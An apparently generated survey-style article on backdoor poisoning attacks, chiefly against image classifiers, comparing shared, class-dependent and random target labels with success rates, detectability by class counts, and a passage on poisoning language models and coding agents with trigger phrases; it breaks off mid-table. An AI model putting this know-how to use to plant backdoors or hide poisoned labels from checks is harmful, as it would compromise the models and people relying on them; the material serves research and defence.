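# Target labels in backdoor poisoning: one shared label or labels that vary by sample

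## How a backdoor is planted through training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes it give an output chosen by an attacker when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker plants the rule by altering part of the data that someone else uses to train the model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the idea with a road-sign classifier that classified stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs. Most research since then has also used image classifiers.

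An image classifier is a function f that takes a picture x and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "deer". Its training set is a collection of pictures, each labeled by a person or program. During training, the network assigns every label a probability for each picture. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the given label, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. It goes through the whole set many times. The procedure doesn't check whether a label is correct. If five hundred pictures with a white square in the corner are labeled "deer", training adjusts the weights to make the network more likely to label those pictures "deer", and the square may be the only thing they have in common.

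### The steps of the attack

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify any picture with a small white square in the corner as "deer".

The attacker first chooses which samples to poison. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker poisons; at 1%, that is 500 pictures, here taken from the nine classes other than deer. The attacker then applies a trigger function T, which turns a picture x into T(x), the same picture with the trigger added. In this case, T turns nine pixels white. The attacker then sets the label of each altered picture, here "deer" for all 500 whatever they show, and releases the data. *Diversity Matters* (2026) describes the same procedure formally, with poisoned pictures replacing the originals. Gu and colleagues instead added poisoned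 copies and kept the originals.

The victim then trains a model on the poisoned set, using any architecture and settings they choose. Once the model is in use, the attacker presents it with T(x). According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. For example, someone who has poisoned a road-sign dataset must still put a sticker on a sign to trigger the backdoor.

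Two numbers measure the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the model labels 9,200 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the label the attacker intended. This count should exclude the 1,000 test pictures that show deer, because a model with no backdoor would label most of them "deer" anyway. If the model labels 8,730 of the other 9,000 as "deer" when the square is added, the attack success rate is 97%. The attacker wants both numbers to be high. A victim who tests the model only on ordinary pictures measures only its clean accuracy, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

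Even without poisoning, the success rate is usually above zero, because every classifier makes some mistakes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measured this baseline on CIFAR-10 models trained with correct labels. Such a model classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. A 6% success rate would therefore be evidence of a backdoor from truck to deer, but not of one from dog to cat.

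### Why a few samples are enough

Poisoning 1% of the data can install a reliable rule without disturbing what the model learns from the other 99%. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a much simplified case exactly. Their data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a small share of one cloud, shifts those points in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the other class's label.

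In this model, the loss of clean accuracy grows with the square of the poisoned share, so halving a small share cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. This happens because the poison moves the safety margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts, and to a first approximation the two effects on accuracy cancel. A smaller share also requires a stronger trigger. For a linear classifier, poisoning a hundred times fewer samples requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn a feature that responds to the trigger, the factor falls to about three. Seddik and Seddik found the same ordering in neural networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10: networks that could adapt their internal features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate. The theory doesn't cover attacks with several possible wrong labels, because it has only two classes and the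 attacker poisons only one of them.

The poisoning rate can also be a misleading measure of the attacker's effort. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a backdoor attack on a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. In models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

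### Who could do it

The attacker in this literature is usually a data supplier. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who contributes samples to the training set but cannot control how the victim trains the model. A contractor who writes or annotates examples would fit this description.

An attacker may not need any relationship with the victim. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image from the old address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculated that $60 spent on expired domains would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in the LAION-400M dataset. The paper also described a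 second route, for sources such as Wikipedia that curators copy at regular intervals. Pages are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, leaving moderators little time to remove the change. When they wrote the paper, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind on a web-scale dataset. Six of the ten datasets they examined adopted their recommended integrity checks.

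Someone who buys an expired domain controls the picture but not its caption, which is in the published list. The attacker can look for addresses with suitable captions but cannot write new ones. Someone who posts a text document, by contrast, controls all of it. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study in which researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic hid instructions in 0.1% of a language model's pretraining text. The backdoor survived later training on clean data. For 92.7% of triggered prompts, a 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. The success rate for a single attempt could be much lower.

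In the opposite case, the attacker supplies labels but never changes a picture, as a crowd worker might. Dey and Islam studied one such attack, FLIP. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data and records how their weights develop. An optimisation procedure then searches for wrong labels on the untouched pictures that would make a new model's weights develop in the same way. With 1,500 wrong labels, 3% of CIFAR-10, the resulting model classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as "deer", while its clean accuracy fell by about three points. The trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. With a small corner patch as the trigger, Dey and Islam reached only 32.4%, where FLIP's inventors had reported 99.9%.

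All of these people have to work through a training process that someone else runs. An attacker who controls training has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts the result if it does well enough on the customer's own test images. The company can poison the data, but it can also change the training settings or write the weights by hand. Both routes remain relevant. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as ways to hijack coding agents.

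The victim of a malicious data supplier has the poisoned samples and can search them, while the customer of a dishonest trainer may have only the finished model. If a backdoor is hard to learn, a dishonest trainer can also keep adjusting the training settings until the model learns it, which a data supplier cannot do.

### Poisoned labels and clean labels

The attack on the deer class changes labels, so it is a poisoned-label attack (often called "dirty-label"). Its weakness is that a person inspecting the samples can notice the wrong labels. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech".

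A clean-label attack avoids the mismatch by adding the trigger to samples that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. In the running example, the attacker would put the white square on pictures of deer, and every label would still be correct. Someone who can alter samples but not labels can also carry out this attack. NIST defines clean-label poisoning by the attacker's lack of control over the labels.

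Clean-label attacks make the backdoor harder to learn. The model can learn to label a picture of a deer "deer" from the animal itself, so training only weakly links the trigger square to that label. *NT-ML* (2025) reports lower success rates for clean-label attacks than for poisoned-label ones. Many effective clean-label attacks compensate with triggers that have to be optimised separately, though *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a trigger that comes from a fixed formula and still outperforms earlier clean-label attacks of comparable visibility.

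An attacker who leaves labels unchanged can poison no more samples than the target class contains. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of equal size, that is 1% of the training set. Leaving labels unchanged also removes most of the attacker's choice of label. An attacker who wants one trigger to make the model classify cats as "truck" and ships as "bird" would normally change the labels of the poisoned samples.

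### BadNets and what came after

Gu and colleagues studied the outsourced-training scenario, first on MNIST and then on American traffic signs. For the digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In their single target attack, every poisoned sample was an image of one chosen digit labeled as another. They trained a model for each of the 90 possible pairs. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the ordinary model, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

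In the traffic-sign experiment, the triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the model classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Part of the effect remained after the team retrained the American model on clean Swedish data to recognize Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

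*BadNets* tested both a shared target label and labels that vary by sample. In its single-target attack, the poisoned samples all come from one class and share one label. The version of this attack that later became standard draws them from every class. *BadNets* also tried an all-to-all attack, in which a triggered 3 becomes a 4 and a triggered 4 becomes a 5, and the attack worked on more than 99% of triggered digits. In a traffic-sign experiment, poisoned samples were given random wrong labels, and the resulting model classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly.

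So alternatives to a shared target label have existed since the attack was introduced. These early successes came under easy conditions, however. MNIST is a simple task, and Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the training. This let them change the step size and batch size, which some runs needed in order to converge.

Since then, most of researchers' new ideas have concerned the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers patches and stickers, faint overlays, real objects such as spectacle frames, reflections, slight warps of the whole image, and patterns that a generator creates separately for each image. The survey classifies labels only as poisoned or clean, which shows whether the attacker changed a label but not which label each sample received. Its formula for the attack success rate allows only one target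 label.

Defences have developed around the same narrow set of attacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the great majority tested only poisoned-label attacks. The papers most often tested BadNets and Blended, a faint-overlay attack, both from 2017. Wang and colleagues report that most work assumes a single target class, and they attribute this to a belief that attacks with several targets seldom succeed.

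That belief may hold only for some labelling rules. FLIP unintentionally breaks the single-target assumption, since only 1,209 of its 1,500 wrong labels in the truck-to-deer attack were "deer". Dey and Islam warn defenders not to assume that all poisoned samples share one label. Researchers have studied the shape of the trigger far more than how much an attacker loses by deliberately varying the label, or how many defences then stop working.

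## The rule that assigns labels to poisoned samples

An attacker who poisons a picture decides how to change it and which label to put on it. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, write these decisions as two functions. The function T adds the trigger, and the labelling rule η (eta) takes the true label and returns the new one. A picture x with true label y becomes the training example (T(x), η(y)). If the attack works, the trained model f gives f(x) = y for ordinary pictures and f(T(x)) = η(y) for triggered ones.

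In this notation, the new label depends only on the true class. *BadNets* uses a wider definition, in which the attacker's target label l(x) can be any function of the input. In practice, almost all published rules fall into four groups. The table shows how each group labels a picture of a truck, using the standard CIFAR-10 class numbers from 0 (airplane) to 9 (truck).

| Labelling rule | Formula | Label of a triggered truck |
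|---|---|---|
| Shared target label (all-to-one) | η = c | "deer" if c = 4, the same as every other poisoned sample |
| Class-dependent labels (here all-to-all) | η(y) = (y + 1) mod K | "airplane", the same as every other triggered truck |
| Trigger-chosen labels | f(T(c, x)) = c | the class c for which the attacker made the trigger |
| Random labels | y′ drawn uniformly from the K classes | any of the ten, with a new draw for each truck |

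K is the number of classes, and "mod K" means the remainder after division by K. With 10 classes numbered from 0 to 9, the last class maps to the first, since (9 + 1) mod 10 = 0.

The shared label has been the default from the start. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which introduced the Blended attack, gives every poisoned sample the same target label. Li, Bai and colleagues wrote in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) that almost all existing backdoor attacks did the same. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, still considers only attackers with one target class, which the defender doesn't know.

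### What it means for a label to be independent of the sample

A shared target label does not depend on the sample at all. If the target label is "deer", a poisoned image gets that label whether it shows a frog or a truck. Anyone who learns the label of one poisoned sample therefore knows the label of all the others.

Random labels can differ from one sample to the next and still be statistically independent of what the samples contain. Li, Bai and colleagues draw each label from all K classes with equal probability, because they want the model's predictions on triggered pictures to scatter. The draw can return the true label, so on CIFAR-10 about a tenth of the poisoned samples are correctly labeled. The random labels in *BadNets* depended slightly on the picture, because they were always wrong. A triggered stop sign could get either of the other two labels but never its own.

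Class-dependent labels vary by sample only through the sample's class. Under the cyclic rule in the table, every deer image with the trigger is labeled "dog", whatever else the image shows. Doan and colleagues point out that the name "all-to-all" overstates what the attacker can do. It suggests that the attacker can have any image classified as any class, but each image has only one possible target class, which the attacker fixed before training.

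With trigger-chosen labels, the attacker can pick the target class when using the model. The trigger function takes the target class c as an input, so changing c changes the trigger. Every image with the same trigger gets the same label, regardless of the image's own class, so Wang and colleagues describe One-to-N, an older attack of this type, as essentially several all-to-one attacks combined in one model. *Marksman Backdoor* replaces the separate triggers with a generator that can make a trigger for any class.

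The word "random" can be confusing here because some class-dependent rules also involve chance. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a random mapping from source classes to targets when they tested attacks with two, five or eight target classes. The attacker draws such a mapping once, and every triggered deer image then gets the same label. With random labels, the attacker draws a label separately for each sample, so two triggered deer images will usually get different labels.

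### An attack as a set of class pairs

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) defines attacks in a way that covers every attack with one trigger and class-dependent or shared labels. An attack consists of a trigger function and a set A of class pairs (s, t), where the trigger sends source class s to target class t. The source and target in a pair must differ. No two pairs may have the same source, but several may have the same target. For example, a shared target label of "deer" on CIFAR-10 corresponds to nine pairs, one for each of the other classes.

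The second condition is needed because a classifier returns one label per picture. Suppose A contained both (deer, truck) and (deer, frog), and let q and r be the shares of triggered deer that the model classifies as "truck" and "frog". No picture can count towards both, so q + r cannot exceed 1. If the first pair succeeds 90% of the time, the second can succeed at most 10% of the time. Xiang and colleagues define a perfectly successful attack as one that minimises the error on every pair at once, which is impossible when two pairs have the same source class. An attacker who wants both outcomes needs a second trigger, or a rule that depends on something other than the class.

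Random labels do not fit this scheme because they give every source class many targets. An attacker who uses them counts any wrong answer as a success.

The smallest attack in the scheme, called one-to-one, has one pair. The stop signs that a sticker turned into speed-limit signs are an example. A partial attack, also called X-to-one, has several source classes, but not all, and a single target. This definition doesn't restrict what happens to triggered pictures from the remaining classes, so the trigger might affect them too. Abad and colleagues call attacks that work only on chosen classes "source-specific". An attacker who doesn't want the trigger to affect ships could add triggered ships with the correct label to the training set, which amounts to setting η(y) = y for that class.

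Wang and colleagues classify the same attacks by X, the number of different targets. X is 1 for a shared label and K for an all-to-all attack. For values in between, the attacker divides the source classes into X groups and gives each group its own target.

With ten classes, the attacker can leave each class alone or send it to one of the nine others. That gives ten options per class and 10¹⁰ − 1 possible attacks, nearly ten billion. Only 5,110 of these have a single target, and only ten are all-to-one. A defence that assumes an all-to-one attack has to consider one candidate per class. Without that assumption, the defender has to work out which source-target pairs the attack uses, and perhaps how many.

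### Varying the trigger and varying the label

Many papers describe their attacks as "sample-specific", which usually means that the trigger, rather than the label, varies by sample. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack as sample-specific if any two different pictures contain different triggers. An encoder network makes each trigger by hiding a short string in the picture as faint noise. The string, which can be the name of the target class, stays the same, but the noise pattern that carries it depends on the picture.

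Every poisoned sample in their attack nevertheless gets the same label. In the main experiments, they poisoned 10% of the training data and always used class 0 as the target. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered pictures from a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on all triggered pictures in a face-recognition test. They also tried classes 1, 2 and 3 as targets, with one target per model.

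The same paper tested how closely the triggers were tied to individual pictures by adding to each test picture a trigger made for a different one. The success rate fell to 23.3% on the ImageNet subset. On faces it was still 98.1%, so the sample-specific triggers worked almost like universal ones there, perhaps because the faces resemble each other and so do their triggers.

Clean-label versions of these attacks also have a single target. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tested one based on the hidden-string attack and one based on WaNet, which warps images slightly, and found that neither worked well. Each poisoned 400 of the 500 training pictures in a single ImageNet class. The triggers varied, but all 400 pictures had the same correct label.

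Two other papers use similar terms with different meanings. In *NoiseAttack* (2024), "sample-specific" means that only images from one victim class are misclassified. The trigger is random noise over the whole image, and the noise level determines which of two target labels the image gets. Each target has its own trigger, so the attack doesn't break the rule against competing pairs.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Impart*, call their attack "label-specific". They use a separate model to compute, for each picture, a small change that makes it resemble the target class, so the trigger depends on the target label. They assign labels by one of the two standard rules, η(y) = c or η(y) = (y + 1) mod K. Under the second, all-to-all rule, a triggered picture of a deer is labeled "dog" and also contains faint dog-like features. A model trained on these pictures could learn the new label from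 the deer, from the added features or from both. This makes *Impart* hard to classify, since the original class determines the label but the trigger also carries information about it.

An attacker can combine a fixed or varying trigger with fixed or varying labels. The original all-to-all attack in *BadNets* used a fixed trigger with varying labels, and the hidden-string attack uses varying triggers with a fixed label. A defence may fail against the hidden-string attack because it expects the same pattern in every picture, and we can't infer from such a failure how it would handle varying labels.

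### Labels that depend on more than the class

A labelling rule could use features finer than the class. For example, one trigger might make the model label brown horses "truck" and white horses "ship". Very little work of this kind seems to exist. Two attacks choose training labels based on the individual picture, but both aim for a single target label once the model is in use.

The labels in the training set don't have to match the behavior the attacker wants. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, write the clean-label rule as η(y) = y. If the attacker poisons only deer images, this rule gives the same labels as the constant rule η = "deer", but the attacker also wants the model to classify a truck image with the trigger as "deer".

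In *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) set a separate probability of relabelling for each picture. They add the trigger to every selected picture but give only some of them the target label, and the rest keep their true labels. They want the model to favour the target class only slightly when the trigger is present, because several defences search for unusually confident predictions.

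To set the probability for a picture, Peng and colleagues first use a model trained on clean data to estimate α, the probability that the picture belongs to the target class. They then choose β, the probability that the backdoored model should give to the target class when the trigger is present. They set β to 0.1 more than the clean model's highest class probability, with a maximum of 0.6. The probability of relabelling, p, follows from

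β = α + (1 − α)p.

If the picture looks nothing like the target class, α is close to 0, and a β of 0.6 gives p = 0.6. If α is 0.5, the same β gives p = 0.2. Two pictures of horses can therefore have different chances of being labeled "deer", depending on how much each resembles a deer. The target class is still the same for every picture, and the picture affects only the probability of receiving that label.

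FLIP, the label-only attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), uses an optimisation that gives each picture a value for every class. A picture's score is the highest value of any wrong class minus the value of the correct one. The attacker relabels the pictures with the highest scores, giving each the wrong class with the highest value. The rule is thus a function of the whole picture, l(x), as in the broad definition from *BadNets*.

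The resulting labels still vary little. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels in the truck-to-deer attack were on pictures of trucks. In their dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the 1,500 were on pictures of dogs, and all but one of the new labels were "cat". The selection step doesn't require this concentration, which probably reflects the models that FLIP imitates. Those models learned from triggered pictures of one class with one shared label.

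FLIP's training labels vary by picture, but the attack has a single target, since Jha and colleagues define success as the model giving every triggered test picture the same fixed label.

Jha and colleagues also describe a version for knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's predictions rather than from human labels. In this version, the attacker can give each sample a probability for every class instead of a single class name, so two samples can have labels that are similar but not identical.

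### What a count of the labels shows

Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of the data by replacing 250 pictures in each class with triggered versions. The victim's easiest check is to count the pictures with each label.

With a shared target label of "deer", the other nine classes lose 250 pictures each and the deer class gains 2,250. The 250 triggered deer pictures keep their label. With cyclic labels, every class loses 250 pictures to the next class and gains 250 from the previous one, so class sizes stay the same.

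| Labelling rule | Labeled "deer" | Labeled "dog" | Wrong labels among "deer" | Wrong labels among "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5,000 | 5,000 | none | none |
| Shared target label | 7,250 | 4,750 | 2,250 (31%), from nine classes | none |
| Cyclic labels | 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 (5%), all cats | 250 (5%), all deer |
| Random labels | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | about 225 (4.5%), from nine classes | about 225 (4.5%), from nine classes |

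Counting the pictures in each class would expose a shared label and identify the target class, but it would not reveal cyclic labels. With random labels, the number of pictures per class varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 15. In a dataset known to be exactly balanced, even a count of 5,012 deer would be suspicious. The attacker can avoid this by shuffling the 2,500 original labels among the poisoned pictures instead of drawing new ones. Trigger-chosen labels can also be balanced, for instance by using ten triggers on 250 pictures each, with 25 from every class.

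These figures assume that poisoned pictures replace the originals. If the attacker adds poisoned copies instead, as Gu and colleagues did, a shared label would result in 7,500 pictures labeled "deer" and 5,000 in each of the other classes. Cyclic labels would keep the classes equal, at 5,250 pictures each, but anyone who knew the dataset's original size would notice that it had grown to 52,500.

Counting the samples in each class helps only if the victim knows what the counts should be, and many datasets are unbalanced before any poisoning. Li, Li and colleagues report that MS-Celeb-1M, the face collection in their experiments, has between 2 and 602 pictures per person. A 45% surplus in one class, like that of the deer above, would not stand out there.

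Smaller attacks are also harder to detect from class counts. Zhu and colleagues tested the standard BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with only 24 poisoned pictures from each of the nine non-target classes, and it succeeded about 82% of the time. Relabeling these 216 pictures leaves 5,216 in the target class and 4,976 in each of the others. The difference is obvious in CIFAR-10, where the classes start out equal, but would not stand out in a collection whose classes naturally vary by a few percent. A clean-label attack that replaces pictures with poisoned versions does not change the counts.

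Even a clear surplus identifies only the class to search. In the 5% example, 5,000 of the 7,250 pictures labeled "deer" really are deer, and the victim still has to find the other 2,250. Checking some of the pictures by hand is more informative than counting. Among 100 randomly chosen pictures labeled "deer", a checker should find about 31 errors under the shared label and about five under the cyclic rule. Those five would all be cats, which might suggest that someone had relabeled them deliberately. Under random labels, the checker should find four or five errors of different kinds, which would look much like ordinary labelling mistakes unless the checker noticed the same white square in all of them.

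## How hard each labelling rule is for a model to learn

A shared target label is the easiest rule for a model to learn, though it leaves the clearest trace in the label counts. If the attacker assigns the label "deer" to every picture that contains a white square, the model can ignore the rest of the picture. It needs only a feature that responds to the square and a strong connection from that feature to the "deer" output. Every poisoned sample strengthens that same connection, whatever else the picture shows.

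Class-dependent labels are harder to learn. Under the cyclic rule, a triggered cat gets the label "deer" and a triggered deer gets "dog". The model has to detect the square, still recognise what the picture shows, and return the label the attacker assigned to that class. The square alone doesn't narrow down the answer, because all ten labels are equally common among the triggered pictures.

Gu and colleagues described the task as a combination of three networks. The first classifies pictures normally. The second is a copy of the first with its outputs renamed, so that it returns "4" for a handwritten 3. The third detects the trigger and selects which of the other two supplies the answer. With a shared label, the second network would be unnecessary, because every picture with the trigger gets the same answer. In practice the victim chooses the architecture, so a single network has to do all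 three jobs. In their all-to-all digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger, which corresponds to the third network. To recognise the class, the model can presumably reuse features it learns from clean pictures anyway.

### Why the trigger can't just raise one score

A classifier scores every class and returns the class with the highest score. The simplest effect a trigger could have is to add a fixed amount to each score. This is enough for a shared label, because if the square adds enough to the "deer" score, the model returns "deer" whenever the square is present.

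Adding a fixed amount to each class's score isn't enough for even the smallest class-dependent rule, which swaps two classes. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify cats as dogs and dogs as cats when the trigger is present. On a picture of a cat, "cat" starts with the higher score, so the trigger has to add more to "dog" than to "cat". On a picture of a dog, it has to do the reverse, so the amounts can't be the same for both pictures.

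The cyclic rule runs into the same problem. Let u(y) be the amount that the trigger adds to the score of class y, and let m(y) be the lead that class y has over the next class on some correctly classified picture of y. The attack needs

u(y + 1) − u(y) > m(y)

for all ten classes, where class 0 follows class 9. If we add up the ten inequalities, the left side is zero, because each u appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The right side is positive, so the inequalities can't all hold. The argument covers any rule that sends every class to a different one, since following such a rule from class to class always leads into a loop. A shared label escapes it because triggered deer stay deer.

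With class-dependent labels, the trigger has to change how the model uses evidence about the input's class. A deep network can do this, for example with internal units that respond only when the trigger and cat-like features occur together. But it has to learn these combinations from the poisoned samples, and different classes need different ones.

### Success rates with one to ten targets

Wang and colleagues measured how much an attack's success rate falls as target classes are added. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 white square as the trigger. Their experiments used one, two, five, eight or ten target classes, with random mappings for two, five and eight and the cyclic rule for ten. They averaged each result over five runs with different random seeds.

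| Poisoning rate | One target | Two targets | Five targets | Ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (100 pictures) | 87.8% | below 72% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| 5% (2,500 pictures) | 97.4% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

At the lower rate, going from one target to ten halves the success rate, a loss of 44 points. At 5% the loss is 10.7 points. Results at 0.5% lie in between, with 81.7% for two targets and 75.9% for ten.

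Part of the reason is that each class pair has few examples. If the attacker spreads 100 poisoned pictures evenly over ten classes, each class gets only ten. With a shared label, the model can learn the target from all 100, but with ten targets, it can learn the one for cats only from the ten triggered cats. At a 5% poisoning rate, there are 250 triggered cats.

But more examples don't close the gap entirely. With 250 pictures for every class pair, the ten-target attack still did slightly worse than the one-target attack with 100 pictures in total. Adding a second target accounts for 8.2 points of the remaining loss at 5%, and going from two targets to ten accounts for only another 2.5. This fits the argument about scores, because with a second target the model can no longer rely on the trigger alone and must also use the picture's class.

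The same difficulty appears during training. Wang and colleagues compared the model's loss on clean and poisoned pictures during the first passes through the data. With one target, the loss fell much faster on poisoned pictures, meaning that the model learned the backdoor before learning to classify ordinary ones. This advantage shrank as they added targets. With ten, the loss was higher on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, so the backdoor had become the harder task.

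### Clean accuracy as a ceiling

If a model has to recognise the class before it can apply the mapping, its ordinary mistakes carry over to the backdoor. For example, if it mistakes a triggered cat for a dog, under the cyclic rule it returns "frog" when the attacker wanted "deer". Such a model's all-to-all success rate can't exceed its accuracy at recognising the class of triggered pictures. That accuracy should be close to its clean accuracy if the trigger hides little of the picture.

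In Wang and colleagues' set-up, a model without a backdoor was 91.7% accurate, which sets the ceiling for the attack with ten targets. That attack's success rate was 86.7%, only five points lower. The ceiling doesn't apply to the attack with one shared label, which is why it could reach 97.4%.

The original all-to-all attack follows the pattern closely. Gu and colleagues' digit classifier misclassified 0.48% of clean digits and failed to return the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered ones. The digit 9 had the most errors in both cases. The all-to-all attack failed at least six times as often as their single-target attacks, although both failure rates are tiny.

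The ceiling is easier to see in later attacks on harder datasets. Nguyen and Tran (2021) tested *WaNet*, whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole image, with both a shared label and cyclic labels. They attributed the lower success with cyclic labels to the target label varying from input to input. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of label with *LIRA*, which trains a trigger generator together with the classifier. Zhao and colleagues compared their attack, Impart, with WaNet and with BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in the image. All of these experiments assume an attacker with some control over training. The table gives clean accuracy for the models with cyclic labels.

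| Attack and dataset | Number of classes | Clean accuracy | Success, shared label | Success, cyclic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, MNIST | 10 | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| WaNet, GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| WaNet, CelebA (faces) | 8 | 79% | 99% | 79% |
| LIRA, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| LIRA, Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 58% | 100% | 59% |
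| WaNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | about 75% | 100% | 74% |
| BppAttack, CIFAR-100 | 100 | about 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Impart, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 76% | 100% | 93% |

With a shared label, attack success is close to 100% everywhere, even on Tiny-ImageNet, where the model misclassifies about four in ten clean images. With cyclic labels, attack success is nearly equal to clean accuracy in most rows. For WaNet on MNIST, it is more than three points below clean accuracy, so something besides recognising the digit must also have been difficult for the model.

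The difficulty of an all-to-all attack seems to depend less on the number of labels than on how well the model can tell the classes apart, although *LIRA* describes these attacks as especially hard on datasets with many labels. The attack works on 98% of triggered signs in GTSRB, which has 43 classes. CelebA has only eight classes in this experiment. Nguyen and Tran made them by combining three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile). The model often gets these combinations wrong, and the backdoor fails about as often.

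Impart is the only attack in the table that clearly exceeds the ceiling, probably because the faint changes that serve as its trigger carry information about the target class. The attacker knows what the picture shows and has already worked out the target, which in effect spares the model from having to recognize the class itself. The changes still need a backdoor to work. When Zhao and colleagues tried them on CIFAR-100 models without one, only 2.9% of the pictures got the intended label.

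LIRA also makes a separate trigger for each picture, but its generator receives only the picture and not the target label. The generator would have to recognise the class from the picture, which may be why LIRA's attack success rate reached only 59% on Tiny-ImageNet. Impart reached 74% there, with almost the same clean accuracy.

### Which mappings are easier to learn

All-to-all attacks have a lower maximum success rate than attacks in which several classes share a target. If cats and dogs both have the target "truck", a model that confuses a cat with a dog still returns the label the attacker wanted. This suggests that an attack with a few targets should work better if classes that look alike share a target.

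Wang and colleagues started from a similar idea about boundaries. A model can group cats with dogs using a simple boundary, because their features lie close together, but it needs a more complicated one to group dogs with trucks. They also expected a mapping to be easier to learn if the target class's features are far from those of the source. Birds have features similar to those of cats and dogs, so learning to classify triggered cats and dogs as birds may interfere with the ordinary classification rule. Classifying them as trucks should interfere less.

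To test these ideas, they measured how similar each pair of classes is. They trained a separate model on the original data, averaged its internal features over all pictures of each class, and took the straight-line distance between the two averages.

For the first test, they generated 200 random mappings with two targets and trained a model on each, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They scored each mapping by its average silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well a set of items divides into groups. For each class it is

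s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other classes in the same group and b is the average distance to the classes in the nearest other group. If a cat's own group is at distance 2 and the other group at distance 8, s is 0.75. If the distances are the other way round, it is −0.75. The correlation between this score and the attack success rate was 0.514. Squared, that is 0.26, so in a simple linear fit the grouping accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success. Most of the random mappings had low scores, which helps to explain why attacks with randomly chosen targets do badly.

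The second test used all-to-all mappings, where each class forms its own group and only the distance to the target can vary. The correlation was 0.416, which Wang and colleagues report as not statistically significant. A correlation that large over 200 mappings would be significant by any standard test, so this result presumably comes from far fewer models. The evidence that distant targets help is weaker than the evidence for grouping.

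They then replaced the usual mappings with ones that group similar classes and use distant targets. The table shows the average gain in success rate over random mappings, or over the cyclic rule when there are as many targets as classes.

| Dataset | Fewest targets tested | Half as many targets as classes | As many targets as classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 points (2 targets) | 9.2 points | 5.8 points | 6.7 points |
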